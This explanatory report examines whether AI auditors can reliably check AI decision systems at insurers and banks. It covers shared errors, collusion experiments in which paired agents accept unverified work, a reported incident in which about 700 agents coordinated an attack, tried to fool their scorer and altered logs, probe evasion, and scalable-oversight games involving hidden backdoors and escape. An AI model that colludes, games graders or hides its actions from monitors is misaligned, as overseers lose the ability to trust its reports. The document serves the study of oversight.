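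A payer can avoid most of the problem by giving the auditor each decision in a new conversation. The experiments used short tasks, so nobody knows how large the effect would be after a long investigation of a bank customer. A new conversation doesn't remove errors that come from the model itself, though. A model that misreads a clause in a policy will probably misread it again. In a March 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 retried seven cases it had got wrong, ten times each, and was wrong all 70 times (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, *Confidently Wrong*, 2026).

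### Errors that come from the records, the policy and past denials

Two completely different models can make the same mistake if they work from the same documents. If the physiotherapist's letter never reached the payer, both the decision system and the auditor will conclude that the knee patient had no physiotherapy. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford policy brief mentioned earlier, notes that medical records often lack information about a patient's life outside the clinic, such as whether anyone can look after them. A patient who lives alone may need a longer nursing home stay. If the record doesn't show that the patient lives alone, both systems may recommend sending them home too early, and so might a doctor who reads only the file.

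Mello and colleagues also warn that tools may not reflect recent changes to coverage policies. There is good evidence that including the current rule in the question can fix this. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian rules on matters such as medical billing, subsidised medicines and vaccination. Without the rules supplied, the models answered between 51.5% and 92.7% of the questions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored highest. When Epstein asked again with the relevant rule included, 86% of the failures became correct answers. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote the answer key himself and nobody has independently reviewed it, but a few mistakes in the key would not account for an improvement this large.

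An auditor should therefore have access to the current policy. But the decision system will normally use the same text, so if the payer's files contain last year's version, both systems will apply it. The text may also leave a question open. On five vaccination questions where the Australian guideline gives no instruction, 82% of the models' answers gave one anyway. An auditor and a decision system could both fill a gap in a payer's criteria this way, and their agreement would look like evidence that the decision was correct.

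The third source of shared error is training on past decisions. Mello and colleagues warn that a tool trained on an insurer's history treats old denials as "true" signals that the care was inappropriate. If 13% of those denials were wrong, as in the federal inspector general's sample from 2019, a decision system and an auditor trained on them would both learn from the same wrong examples. Mello told KFF Health News that AI could "replicate a bad human system", though she said the team had also found benefits.

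Testing the auditor against past decisions would hide the problem. Suppose an insurer's reviewers had for years wrongly refused knee scans to patients who had done their physiotherapy at home. An auditor that repeated the mistake would score well because it matched the old decisions, while one that corrected it would score lower. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about panels of AI judges, which may all repeat an error if they share reference answers.

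These warnings are plausible, but Mello and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well AI tools work in insurance, so we don't know how much each source of error contributes. Switching models has limited benefit for a payer because the new model would still read the same incomplete record.

### Choosing a different model or a different method

The obvious remedy is to make the auditor less like the decision system. Hossain and colleagues found one effective combination, which was to pair leading models with much smaller, freely available ones. The two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies were more accurate without the small models, at 93.3%.

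The small models differ from the leading ones partly because they are wrong much more often: on average, they were right 66% of the time. In the claims example, an auditor with that accuracy and completely unrelated errors would miss 6,800 wrong decisions, almost as many as the 8,000 missed by the 95% accurate auditor that shares errors. It would also raise about 333,000 false alarms, eight times as many as the more accurate auditor. Choosing an auditor that differs from the system it audits is therefore not much use if the auditor is this inaccurate.

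Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with two classifiers, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both kinds of model graded essays, chatbot replies and other writing against set criteria. On the errors that one classifier, Jev, made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. For the other classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

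Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a sequence in which the classifier settles the cases it is confident about and a language model handles the rest. This was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, so its main benefit was lower cost. The two methods were less different than they seem, since Perplexity built the Decider by retraining a Qwen language model. The human graders may also have followed unwritten habits, as claims reviewers do, which would make both kinds of software appear to make the same errors.

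#### Fixed rules

Software that applies fixed rules would differ more from the audited system than another language model would. It would check each condition in the policy separately, such as whether the patient had six weeks of physiotherapy and, if not, whether an exception applies. Simpson and colleagues tested this approach on policies with nested exceptions, where one condition waives a requirement and another can cancel the waiver. On 20 difficult construction insurance cases, three of four language model set-ups failed the same case, while the rule engine got all 20 right. In their first round of tests, every error the language models made was a wrongful rejection, so an auditor that shared these errors would let wrong denials through.

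The perfect score is weak evidence, because the right answers came from the same formal rules that the engine applied. Simpson and colleagues also work for Aethis, the company that builds the engine. The engine also did better than three leading models on 949 legal questions that other researchers had written, which is stronger evidence. But Aethis uses language models to draft the rules, so a rule can still contain a misread clause, and the error would then affect every claim the clause covers. However, a person can read the rule and correct it once.

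In tests on financial data, rules also avoided some errors that language models share. *ReguSim* (2026) had language models look for market abuse in simulated trades. In some cases, all of them flagged an innocent trade because of suspicious trades near it, while simpler detectors that used features of the trade itself did not. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, fixed rules caught 78% of the suspicious money laundering alerts, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious. A bank that used such rules as its auditor would need many people to review the false alarms.

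A payer can use rules for the exact parts of a policy, but they are a poor fit for questions that need medical judgement, such as whether a patient's pain is severe enough to justify a scan. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system that combines rules with a language model to help people review medical coverage policies, and reports a 4.5% gain in accuracy and 44% lower computing costs. Hassanzadeh works at Optum, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group. The paper does not report whether the combination made different errors from a language model alone, which an auditor would need to know.

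Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends checking AI with several methods, including human review, fixed rules and models with different training. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) gives similar advice to banks, because AI judges with similar training may agree for the wrong reasons. This advice is sensible, but the results for classifiers show that a payer can't assume different methods make different mistakes.

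### What an insurer or a bank would have to measure

An insurer needs to know what share of its own system's wrong decisions its auditor passes. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend checking each pairing of a model and a judge against known right answers. The insurer would need a random sample of decisions and the right answer for each, from doctors who have not seen the verdict of either the system or the auditor. It could then compare the auditor's error rate on the system's wrong decisions with its error rate on the correct ones. In the example, both rates are 5% if the errors are unrelated. If the auditor shares 40% of the system's errors, the rates are 40% on the wrong decisions and 4.3% on the correct ones.

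Hossain and colleagues suggest that about 100 trusted answers are enough to estimate how far judges' errors overlap. But their judges were wrong much more often than a good claims system. If 2% of an insurer's decisions are wrong, 100 files will contain about two wrong decisions, and 1,000 files will contain about 20. Of those 20, the auditor would miss about one if its errors were unrelated to the claims system's, and about eight if it shared 40% of the system's errors. A sample of 1,000 is therefore enough to tell these two cases apart, but the insurer would need roughly 5,000 files to estimate the share of common errors to within about 10 percentage points.

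The insurer should calculate the figure separately for wrong denials and wrong approvals, since an auditor could be good at finding one and poor at finding the other. It should also run the auditor exactly as it does in daily work, because of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found. It should repeat the measurement whenever either system changes. Simpson and colleagues saw GPT-5.4's score on their construction insurance cases rise from 96.6% to 100% within a month with no announced change of version, and another unannounced change might make a model worse.

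A bank would find this harder, because it may never learn whether the restaurant owner who deposited $9,000 a day was laundering money. It could ask experienced investigators to judge a sample of alerts without seeing how either system classified them. But if the bank trained its systems on those investigators' past decisions, the investigators could repeat the errors the bank is looking for. Investigators from another bank would be a better choice.

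## Can AI auditors and the systems they audit collude?

*Collusion* means that agents act together, by agreement or settled habit, against the rules or interests they were meant to serve. Two systems that make the same mistakes are not necessarily colluding, since this can happen without any communication between them. An auditor that colluded with a decision system could let through errors that it was able to find.

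### Agreement, habit and shared error

Suppose a payer's system denies a knee scan because it overlooked the physiotherapist's letter, and the AI auditor passes the denial. If the two systems can exchange messages, they may have agreed that the auditor will accept a short summary in place of the medical record. The auditor may instead have learned to be lenient because it was rewarded for passing decisions but not for objecting. Or it may have overlooked the same letter, which is a shared error rather than collusion. In all three cases, the patient goes without the scan and the payer sees the same reassuring rate of agreement between the two systems.

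The payer needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. Replacing the model might remove a shared error, but the new model could learn the same behavior if the payer rewarded it the same way.

Competition law draws a similar line between companies that agree to raise prices and companies that learn to follow each other's prices without communicating. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) explains that the world's major economies punish explicit agreements but mostly tolerate silent coordination, partly because people find it so hard to sustain. AI agents may find it easier. In the paper's experiments, agents running the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing firms and tended to keep them high, even when instructed not to collude. Setting prices is a different task from auditing, but the result shows that agents can develop harmful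 behavior without leaving any agreement for an investigator to find.

To tell the causes apart, a payer could rerun the auditor on old files and change one thing at a time. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest replaying past interactions under altered conditions and checking whether the coordination continues when the agents can't communicate normally. Suppose an auditor passes 40% of the decision system's errors in daily use. If it still passes 40% after the payer erases its memory of earlier cases, the likely cause is shared error. If the figure falls to 10%, something in that memory was making the auditor lenient. The payer could then restore the memory but delete the other system's messages, to see whether the messages were the cause.

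This test can give the wrong answer. If the developer has retrained the auditor on feedback that favoured passing decisions, the habit is in the model itself, so it will remain after the auditor's memory is erased and look like a shared error. The opposite mistake is also possible, because models' leniency towards their own work also shrinks in a new conversation.

Asking an AI auditor for its reasons may not reveal collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* describes agents that researchers could steer towards extreme collusion or fierce competition. Another language model that read the agents' written reasoning could not detect the difference. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* reports an experiment at the security company Check Point in which an agent broke a rule more often after it saw scripted teammates change their minds and break it. In more than 400 violations,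 the agent never cited a teammate as a reason.

### A game in which agents check each other's work

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a game that resembles an audit. Cahyono (2026) describes their findings in *Sticky Collusion* and uses a version of the game for new experiments.

In Cahyono's version, two agents, Alice and Bob, each test a short program and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange evidence and decide whether to accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, which lists every step the partner took. But the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject.

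An agent earns 10 points for correctly judging its partner's answer, and another 10 if its partner correctly judges the agent's answer, so accepting usually earns more than rejecting. The game counts a round as collusive if both agents accept, because neither can have seen the complete log.

Shi and colleagues found such collusion in 94% of runs across ten models, according to Cahyono. Sometimes the agents agreed to it openly. In one of Cahyono's own runs, an agent proposed "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other runs, one agent privately relaxed the rule.

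"Collusion" is too harsh a word for this. The agents broke a rule together, but the rule was impossible to follow, and much of the work they accepted was correct. Cahyono calls the start of the behaviour a reasonable adaptation, but he is worried because it continues after the reason for it has gone.

### What ends the habit

Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in two rounds, then saved their history. He resumed each history several times, changing one thing each time, so that he could compare every pair with itself. He used 15 histories from each of three models, made by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and ran 1,325 continuations. The table shows the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

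| Change after the habit formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Agents lose 10 points for accepting without the log, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
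| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the agents needed the reward to start colluding, though not to continue. When Cahyono took histories in which the agents had not yet colluded and changed the rule to allow summaries, nearly all the agents accepted summaries at once, so simple repetition of past behavior doesn't explain why they kept colluding without the reward.

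Replacing one agent had mixed results. With the reward off, the replacement always rejected, which ended the mutual acceptance, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56 to 99% of its verdicts. With the reward on, the replacement usually learned to accept as well. Cahyono also tried replacements that ran a different model from the remaining agent, and mutual acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. It returned least often when he paired GPT-6-Luna with Gemini.

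Erasing both memories stopped the collusion every time, but erasing only part of them usually didn't. Cahyono removed the agents' past messages, their private notes and the reasons they had given for their verdicts, one at a time. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing part, stopping only when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages.

The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that the complete log could get through, and made Bob's work faulty to see whether Alice would notice. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only two of 135 cases. They stopped colluding immediately, without first being penalized or caught.

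In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked the agents whether they had received the complete log, and warned that a "no" would take 10 points from their partner. None of them lied in 60 answers. The agents also rarely accepted work after their partner had admitted it might be wrong. For this model at least, the habit of accepting summaries didn't extend to covering up for a partner.

These results come from a single-author preprint that used one game. Cahyono studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded rounds, and he acknowledges that slower pairs might stop more easily. His agents could also see their entire history, whereas a commercial product might store only a summary. In a pilot that used a database search task instead, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had ended almost stopped the collusion, although only five pairs took part. The size of the effect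 depends on the model and the task, so these percentages are a poor basis for predicting how a claims auditor would behave.

### What the game suggests about claims

An insurer could create similar conditions by accident. Suppose its policy requires the auditor to compare every denial with the full medical record, but the software supplies only a summary. The insurer also rewards the auditor for clearing many cases and for reaching verdicts that later turn out to be right. If 98% of the decision system's verdicts are correct and the auditor earns 10 points for each correct verdict of its own, an auditor that passed everything would average 9.8 points per case, while one that objected to every case because the record was incomplete would average 0.2. Asking for the missing documents would also slow the auditor down.

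If the game's results carry over to insurance, which the experiments didn't test, such an auditor would learn to pass denials on the basis of a summary, and might continue after the insurer changed the reward. Two differences weaken the comparison. First, Alice and Bob judge each other, so each gains when the other is lenient. A payer's decision system doesn't normally grade its auditor, so leniency in a payer's audit is more likely to be one-sided. If the decision system does nothing to encourage or exploit that leniency, it can hardly be called collusion. Second, the habit in Cahyono's experiments depended on memory. An auditor that starts every case in a new conversation has no past cases to learn from, unless the developer uses them to retrain the model.

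The comparison still suggests two easy precautions. The payer should give the auditor the whole record and let it answer "not enough evidence" without losing credit. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden that supports the second. In their model, an agent that faces an impossible task and gets credit only for finishing may do better by breaking the rules than by stopping. Giving it credit for recognising that it can't finish safely can make stopping the better choice. Gans and Holden have not tested the idea in a working company.

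### Whether it has happened

News coverage of AI in health claims has not revealed a case of an AI auditor colluding with the system it audits. Banks are harder to judge because they keep their alerts and investigations confidential. The lack of reported cases is weak reassurance in either industry, since successful collusion would produce an audit that reports no problems.

Hospitals and insurers mostly use AI against each other at present. CNA's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle* reports that hospitals use AI to document services with billing codes that pay more, while insurers use it to find charges they consider unwarranted. The Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers estimate that more aggressive coding with AI may account for about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. The insurers have a stake in this estimate, but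 it shows why neither side has much reason to make its software lenient toward the other.

An insurer's decision system and its auditor have no such opposing interests, because both serve the same company. The rivalry that now makes collusion unlikely would also disappear if one company's software ran both sides of a dispute, as in the UnitedHealth patent filings described by HEALTH CARE un-covered.

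The clearest real example of unauthorised coordination comes from AI development. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Much of their joint effort went into finding ways to fool the automated scorer that would grade their work. Some agents risked their own results by running experiments to gather information for the others.

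Only the systems under examination coordinated. The scorer took no part, so the incident isn't an example of an auditor colluding, but it does show that agents can start to cooperate against a check without being told to. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and had some success on a small scale. The investigators depended on OpenAI for access, and they gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the exact counts may be off. However, they had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files as evidence that the coordination took place.

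### Why collusion detectors can mislead

A payer could try to detect collusion with software that reads the agents' messages, or with a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity while it writes. Published probes have seemed almost perfect, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that these probes mostly detect whether someone told an agent to collude, not whether it decided to.

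Mohsin and Rahman simulated thousands of discussions in which groups of agents chose between two options. Some groups included agents with secret instructions to push the worse option. The researchers also tested agents that received the same instructions and refused, a comparison that earlier studies had left out. They measured each collusion detector by the chance that it gave a random colluder a higher score than a random refuser, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A published type of probe scored 0.46. The best probe they trained scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the secret instructions from the text the model was reading.

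They also found that earlier tests had sometimes scored a discussion after the vote. A simple rule that flagged any vote for the worse option was almost perfect at that point but found nothing before the vote. Reading the public discussion wasn't much better, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the worse option before the vote.

Mohsin and Rahman did find some trace of the decision to collude. They gave agents identical instructions, let each one choose whether to join, and trained a probe to distinguish the internal activity of those that joined from that of those that didn't. At a setting that raised a false alarm in 1% of honest discussions, the best version caught 45% of collusion attempts. If a payer monitored 100,000 exchanges between its systems and 100 involved collusion, the probe would catch 45 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would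 be real. A payer that rents its model over the internet usually couldn't use a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

The detectors did worst when nobody had told the agents to collude, which is perhaps the kind of collusion an insurer is most likely to cause by accident. On recorded games of this kind from Shi and colleagues, one of Mohsin and Rahman's probes did no better than guessing. A simple program that counted the words in the messages scored 0.89, because the agents discussed their collusion openly. An insurer should keep the messages between its systems and read some of them before paying for anything more elaborate. But reading messages would not reveal an auditor that had become lenient without saying so.

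### Tools borrowed from the fight against cartels

Idowu and colleagues ask how far the methods long used against colluding companies apply to AI. They group these methods into sanctions, leniency for whistleblowers, monitoring, market design and governance. Their paper is a conceptual survey and doesn't test the methods together, but experiments by others give some idea of how each might work.

*Sanctions* are meant to make the penalty for collusion outweigh the gain. In 2016, the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion. The operator of an AI system can lower an agent's reward, take away its tools or exclude it from the work. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues cite, a large enough penalty almost eliminated collusion between agents that set prices. In Cahyono's game, however, a penalty had no clear effect unless a message also explained it, and even then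 two of the three models mostly kept colluding. The results may differ because the pricing agents learned from the penalty during training, while Cahyono's agents only saw a lower score in their records. Sanctions are also hard to apply when investigators may be unable to work out which part of a system caused the collusion, and a developer can replace a penalised model with a nearly identical one that has a clean record.

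*Leniency* for whistleblowers encourages members of a cartel to betray each other. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel it belonged to. An operator could likewise protect the first agent to report a collusive arrangement, or reward agents that catch others. But an agent that habitually goes easy on the systems it audits may not recognise this as collusion, and so may not report it. Agents might also file false reports against others, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward.

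There is some evidence that AI agents will report each other. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. One found a way to trick the software that checked the proofs, and the trick spread to others even though their instructions forbade cheating. Some agents then examined the suspicious proofs, warned the rest and filed complaints. An insurer could also let agents file complaints, but it would need someone to read them. The insurer could also ask the auditor whether it had seen the full record, since GPT-6-Luna answered that question honestly in Cahyono's test.

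Software is easier to monitor than executives because an operator can log its every message and action. But Idowu and colleagues warn that investigators can't tell coordination from mere similarity unless they know what normal behaviour looks like, and nobody may know that for a new kind of system. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary text or learn to avoid whatever the monitor looks for. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about a probe and told the colluders to evade it, the probe caught 55% of attempts, down from 87%.

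According to Market Business News, Gans and Holden's model predicts that more frequent audits will deter some agents from breaking the rules but give the others more reason to hide what they did. A fall in detected violations could therefore reflect better behaviour or better concealment. In the model, occasional random audits can deter every kind of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't predict which cases the auditor will choose, and the penalty is large enough. For a payer, preserving the evidence means storing the logs where neither the decision system nor the auditor can change them.

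*Market design* tries to make collusion difficult from the start. Governments use sealed bids so that companies can't see each other's offers. Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting communication between agents, hiding their identities and mixing different models. Limiting communication can go wrong, as it did in the game, where a tight limit on messages made the rule impossible to follow. A payer should restrict casual conversation between its systems but never the evidence that the auditor needs. Mixing models is not guaranteed to work either, because the habit often returned after Cahyono brought in a different model.

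*Governance* covers who controls the arrangement. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team responsible for an agent's performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. At an insurer, the manager responsible for processing claims quickly should therefore have no say in how the auditor is rewarded. They also suggest changing auditors regularly, though a replacement that receives the old auditor's notes might also pick up its habits. People should be able to shut the systems down, but they can't monitor millions of interactions a day, so the operator will probably use AI for some of the monitoring. Idowu and colleagues point out that this AI could also join the collusion.

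## Who checks the AI auditor, and where the chain of checks can end

An insurer that uses AI to watch its systems for collusion has added another system that can fail and needs to be checked. No company can add auditors forever, so every chain of checks has to stop somewhere. An auditor can miss an error because it can't detect it or because it has no reason to look for it, and most proposals for ending the chain address only one of these problems.

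### What another layer adds

In the million-claim example, an AI auditor that shared 40% of the decision system's errors passed 8,000 wrong decisions. Suppose the insurer buys a second auditor to recheck everything the first one passed. If the second auditor missed only 5% of those errors, 400 would remain. If it repeated 80% of the first auditor's misses, 6,400 would remain, and the second audit would have found only 1,600.

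| Share of the remaining errors that each new auditor also misses | Errors left after one more auditor | After two more | After three more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| 40% | 3,200 | 1,280 | 512 |
| 80% | 6,400 | 5,120 | 4,096 |

At 80%, the insurer would need 14 more auditors to get below the 400 errors that one sufficiently different auditor would leave. Even 14 is optimistic, because each auditor removes the easier errors and leaves the harder ones. If 3,000 of the 8,000 decisions were wrong because a document never reached the payer, no auditor that reads only the payer's files will find those errors.

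Each layer also raises false alarms. The first auditor passed 938,000 correct decisions. If the second objects to just 3% of them, people will have to read about 28,000 false alarms to find 1,600 errors. That is nearly 18 false alarms per error, compared with 3.5 for the first auditor. The insurer might do better to spend the money on someone who phones clinics to ask for missing documents, which could uncover errors that re-reading would not.

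### When the auditor is weaker than the system it audits

An auditor may also be less capable than the system it checks. A payer might choose a cheaper model because reading every claim a second time is expensive, or an older model because it has tested that model for years and trusts it more than a new one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this problem by having language models play games against each other. A player called the Houdini tries to get away with something, and a player called the Guard tries to stop it. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is the Houdini's, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

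1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400))

so a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini in each game, and compared these ratings with the model's general ability, taken from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, because more capable models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked, not because they hid it better.

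The researchers then calculated the results of *nested oversight*, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one, and so on. The table gives their estimates for a final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, using the best number of steps.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
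| Mafia | Help a group work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is less impressive given that a judge tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimates fall further when the gap exceeds 400 points.

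More steps don't always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched in the game, and general ability helps both equally. By the formula, a Guard that faces a Houdini 400 points stronger succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the chance of success at each step to 24%, but lowers the chance that both succeed to 6%. If the gap is still 400 points but the game favours the Guard by 400 points, the Guard succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. Engels and colleagues likewise found that nesting can help when the game favours the Guard, but that a single step seems best when it favours the Houdini.

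These numbers are a poor forecast for health claims. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the rest by assuming that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The models they used are also well behind those of late 2026. The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, but a payer's decision system doesn't normally try to hide its errors, so a weaker auditor could do much better on claims.

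The study is more useful as advice on designing the audit. A payer that has to use a weaker auditor should make the auditor's task easier than the decision system's. For example, it could ask the auditor only whether the clinical note cited in a denial exists and supports the stated reason, or give the auditor documents that arrived after the decision.

### Auditors who check one another

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Hurwicz helped found mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a result the designer wants. Such rules need someone to enforce them, and the enforcers may be self-interested too. One way to avoid an endless line of enforcers is to arrange them in a circle, so that each answers to another.

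An insurer could hire three auditing firms and have each recheck a sample of the claims that another had passed. A firm that skipped its work would risk exposure by a competitor, and the insurer would not need a fourth firm to check the other three. This gives each firm a reason to check carefully, provided it gains from exposing the others. If all three would rather avoid the effort, they may learn to overlook each other's faults, as the paired agents did in Cahyono's game.

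A circle is much less useful against shared errors. If the three firms' auditors each miss 5% of the 20,000 wrong decisions independently, all three will miss only two or three of the same decisions. If they all miss the same 40% because they share the decision system's errors, they will agree on 8,000 wrong decisions. When they disagree, someone outside the circle still has to decide which of them is right.

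### Secret tests and planted errors

David Rahman, another economist, proposed a different answer in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). Suppose an owner pays a monitor to watch a worker, and watching takes effort. If the worker always works hard, the monitor can stay at home and report every day that all was well. In Rahman's solution, the owner occasionally tells the worker in secret to slack off, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. The monitor can't tell which days are tests, so they have a reason to watch every day.

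An insurer could do the same to an auditing firm by planting wrong decisions, or *seeded errors*, among the real ones. Suppose 1% of files contain a seeded error, only a full check reveals it, and the firm saves $5 each time it runs a cheap check instead. The firm then loses money by running cheap checks if the insurer deducts more than $500 for each seeded error it passes. The deduction affects the firm's managers, who choose the software, so it works even if the software doesn't respond to financial incentives. It stops working if someone tells the firm which files are tests.

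Seeded errors can also measure how good the auditor is. An insurer could take 200 approvals that several doctors agreed were right, change each verdict to a denial, and mix them with the day's real decisions. If the auditor passes 10 of the 200, its miss rate on planted errors is about 5%, give or take three percentage points. If the system's error rate is 2%, the insurer would have to sample about 10,000 real files at random to find 200 wrong decisions. The insurer must keep a private list of the planted denials and remove them before any reach patients. A bank that plants fake suspicious transactions must stop them before they become a report to the Treasury.

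But testing auditors on errors made by switching the verdict can make the worse auditor look better. These errors come from cases that the decision system got right. In the million-claim example, the auditor that shares 40% of the system's errors is wrong on 4.3% of those cases, while the auditor with unrelated errors is wrong on 5%. The insurer would therefore score the first auditor slightly higher, even though it misses eight times as many of the system's real errors.

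The remedy is to plant mistakes that the decision system made in the past, with the original documents. The worse auditor would miss about 80 of 200 such errors. The planted errors must come from appeals or from files that people chose at random, because errors found by an earlier version of the auditor are the kind it can find. An insurer still can't plant a kind of error that nobody has discovered.

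### Outcomes that arrive later

A payer or a bank can also wait for someone outside the company to reach a conclusion. An independent reviewer may overturn a denial, a court may rule that a policy was unlawful, or the police may ask about a customer whose transactions raised no alert. These outsiders don't depend on the AI auditor, so their conclusions can expose errors that the auditor and the decision system share.

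To use appeals this way, an insurer would check whether the auditor had passed each denial that a reviewer later reversed. If the auditor had passed 300 of 400 reversed denials, the insurer should worry. It should exclude reversals that depended on new documents, since the auditor couldn't have read those. Even then, the result would cover only denials that people appealed, and no wrongly approved claims.

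A bank can do something similar with police inquiries. If the police ask about 500 customers and the bank's monitoring had already raised alerts on 300 of them, the monitoring missed 40%. The bank should leave out any inquiries that started with its own suspicious activity reports, because otherwise its monitoring may seem to have predicted inquiries that it caused.

Court cases are slower. The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict filed their case in 2023, and by the time a court rules, an insurer may have replaced both its decision system and its auditor. But a ruling can settle what the right answer was, which another AI auditor can't do. If a judge finds that a policy unlawfully required physiotherapy before a knee scan, every denial based on that requirement was wrong, even if multiple auditors agreed with it.

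### Legal liability

Liability could end the chain of checks by making one party pay for any remaining errors. A company that has to compensate every wrongly denied patient has a financial reason to find out whether its auditor works, and the government doesn't have to tell it how to check.

How much reason liability gives a company to look for its errors depends on how often it has to pay for them. Suppose an insurer saves $1,000 by wrongly denying a scan, and one wrongly denied patient in 100 sues and recovers the $1,000. The insurer pays an average of $10 per wrong denial and keeps $990. Patients in private employers' health plans are in a similar position, because federal law generally lets them recover the refused benefit but not damages for the harm the refusal caused. Penalties would need to be far higher than the cost of the care to give the insurer a reason to look for its errors.

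Making the auditor's vendor liable as well could help, since the vendor knows more than the insurer about how the product fails. But the two companies may blame each other, or the contract may cap what the vendor owes. Liability also tends to punish only one of the two kinds of error. A bank that faces large penalties for missing a crime, and none for reporting an innocent restaurant owner, has a reason to report anyone it has doubts about.

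The threat of a lawsuit can lead people to fund a search for errors, but it doesn't help them determine the right answer in a particular case. Someone still has to know how to find the errors.

### A blind sample read by people

The most direct way to find errors that an AI auditor has missed is for people to re-read some of the claims it passed, without knowing what either system decided. In the million-claim example, if the auditor's errors are unrelated to the decision system's, it passes 932,000 claims, of which 1,000 are wrong. A reviewer who is always right should find about three errors in a random sample of 3,000 of these claims. If the auditor shares 40% of the decision system's errors, it passes 946,000 claims, of which 8,000 are wrong, and the reviewer should find about 25 errors in a sample of the same size.

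Both numbers will vary by chance, but the first would usually be between zero and seven, and the second between 16 and 35. An insurer that decided in advance to treat ten or more errors as a warning would draw the wrong conclusion less than once in 500 attempts. At ten minutes per file, the review would take 500 hours, or about a third of one person's working year.

Reviewers do make mistakes, though, and with so few real errors in the sample, even a low rate of mistakes can distort the count. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of correct decisions, that adds about 30 false errors, so the insurer would count 33 errors instead of 3, or 55 instead of 25. A second doctor should re-read the disputed files without seeing the first doctor's answer. This takes only about a day's work and removes most of the false errors if the two doctors don't tend to make the same mistakes.

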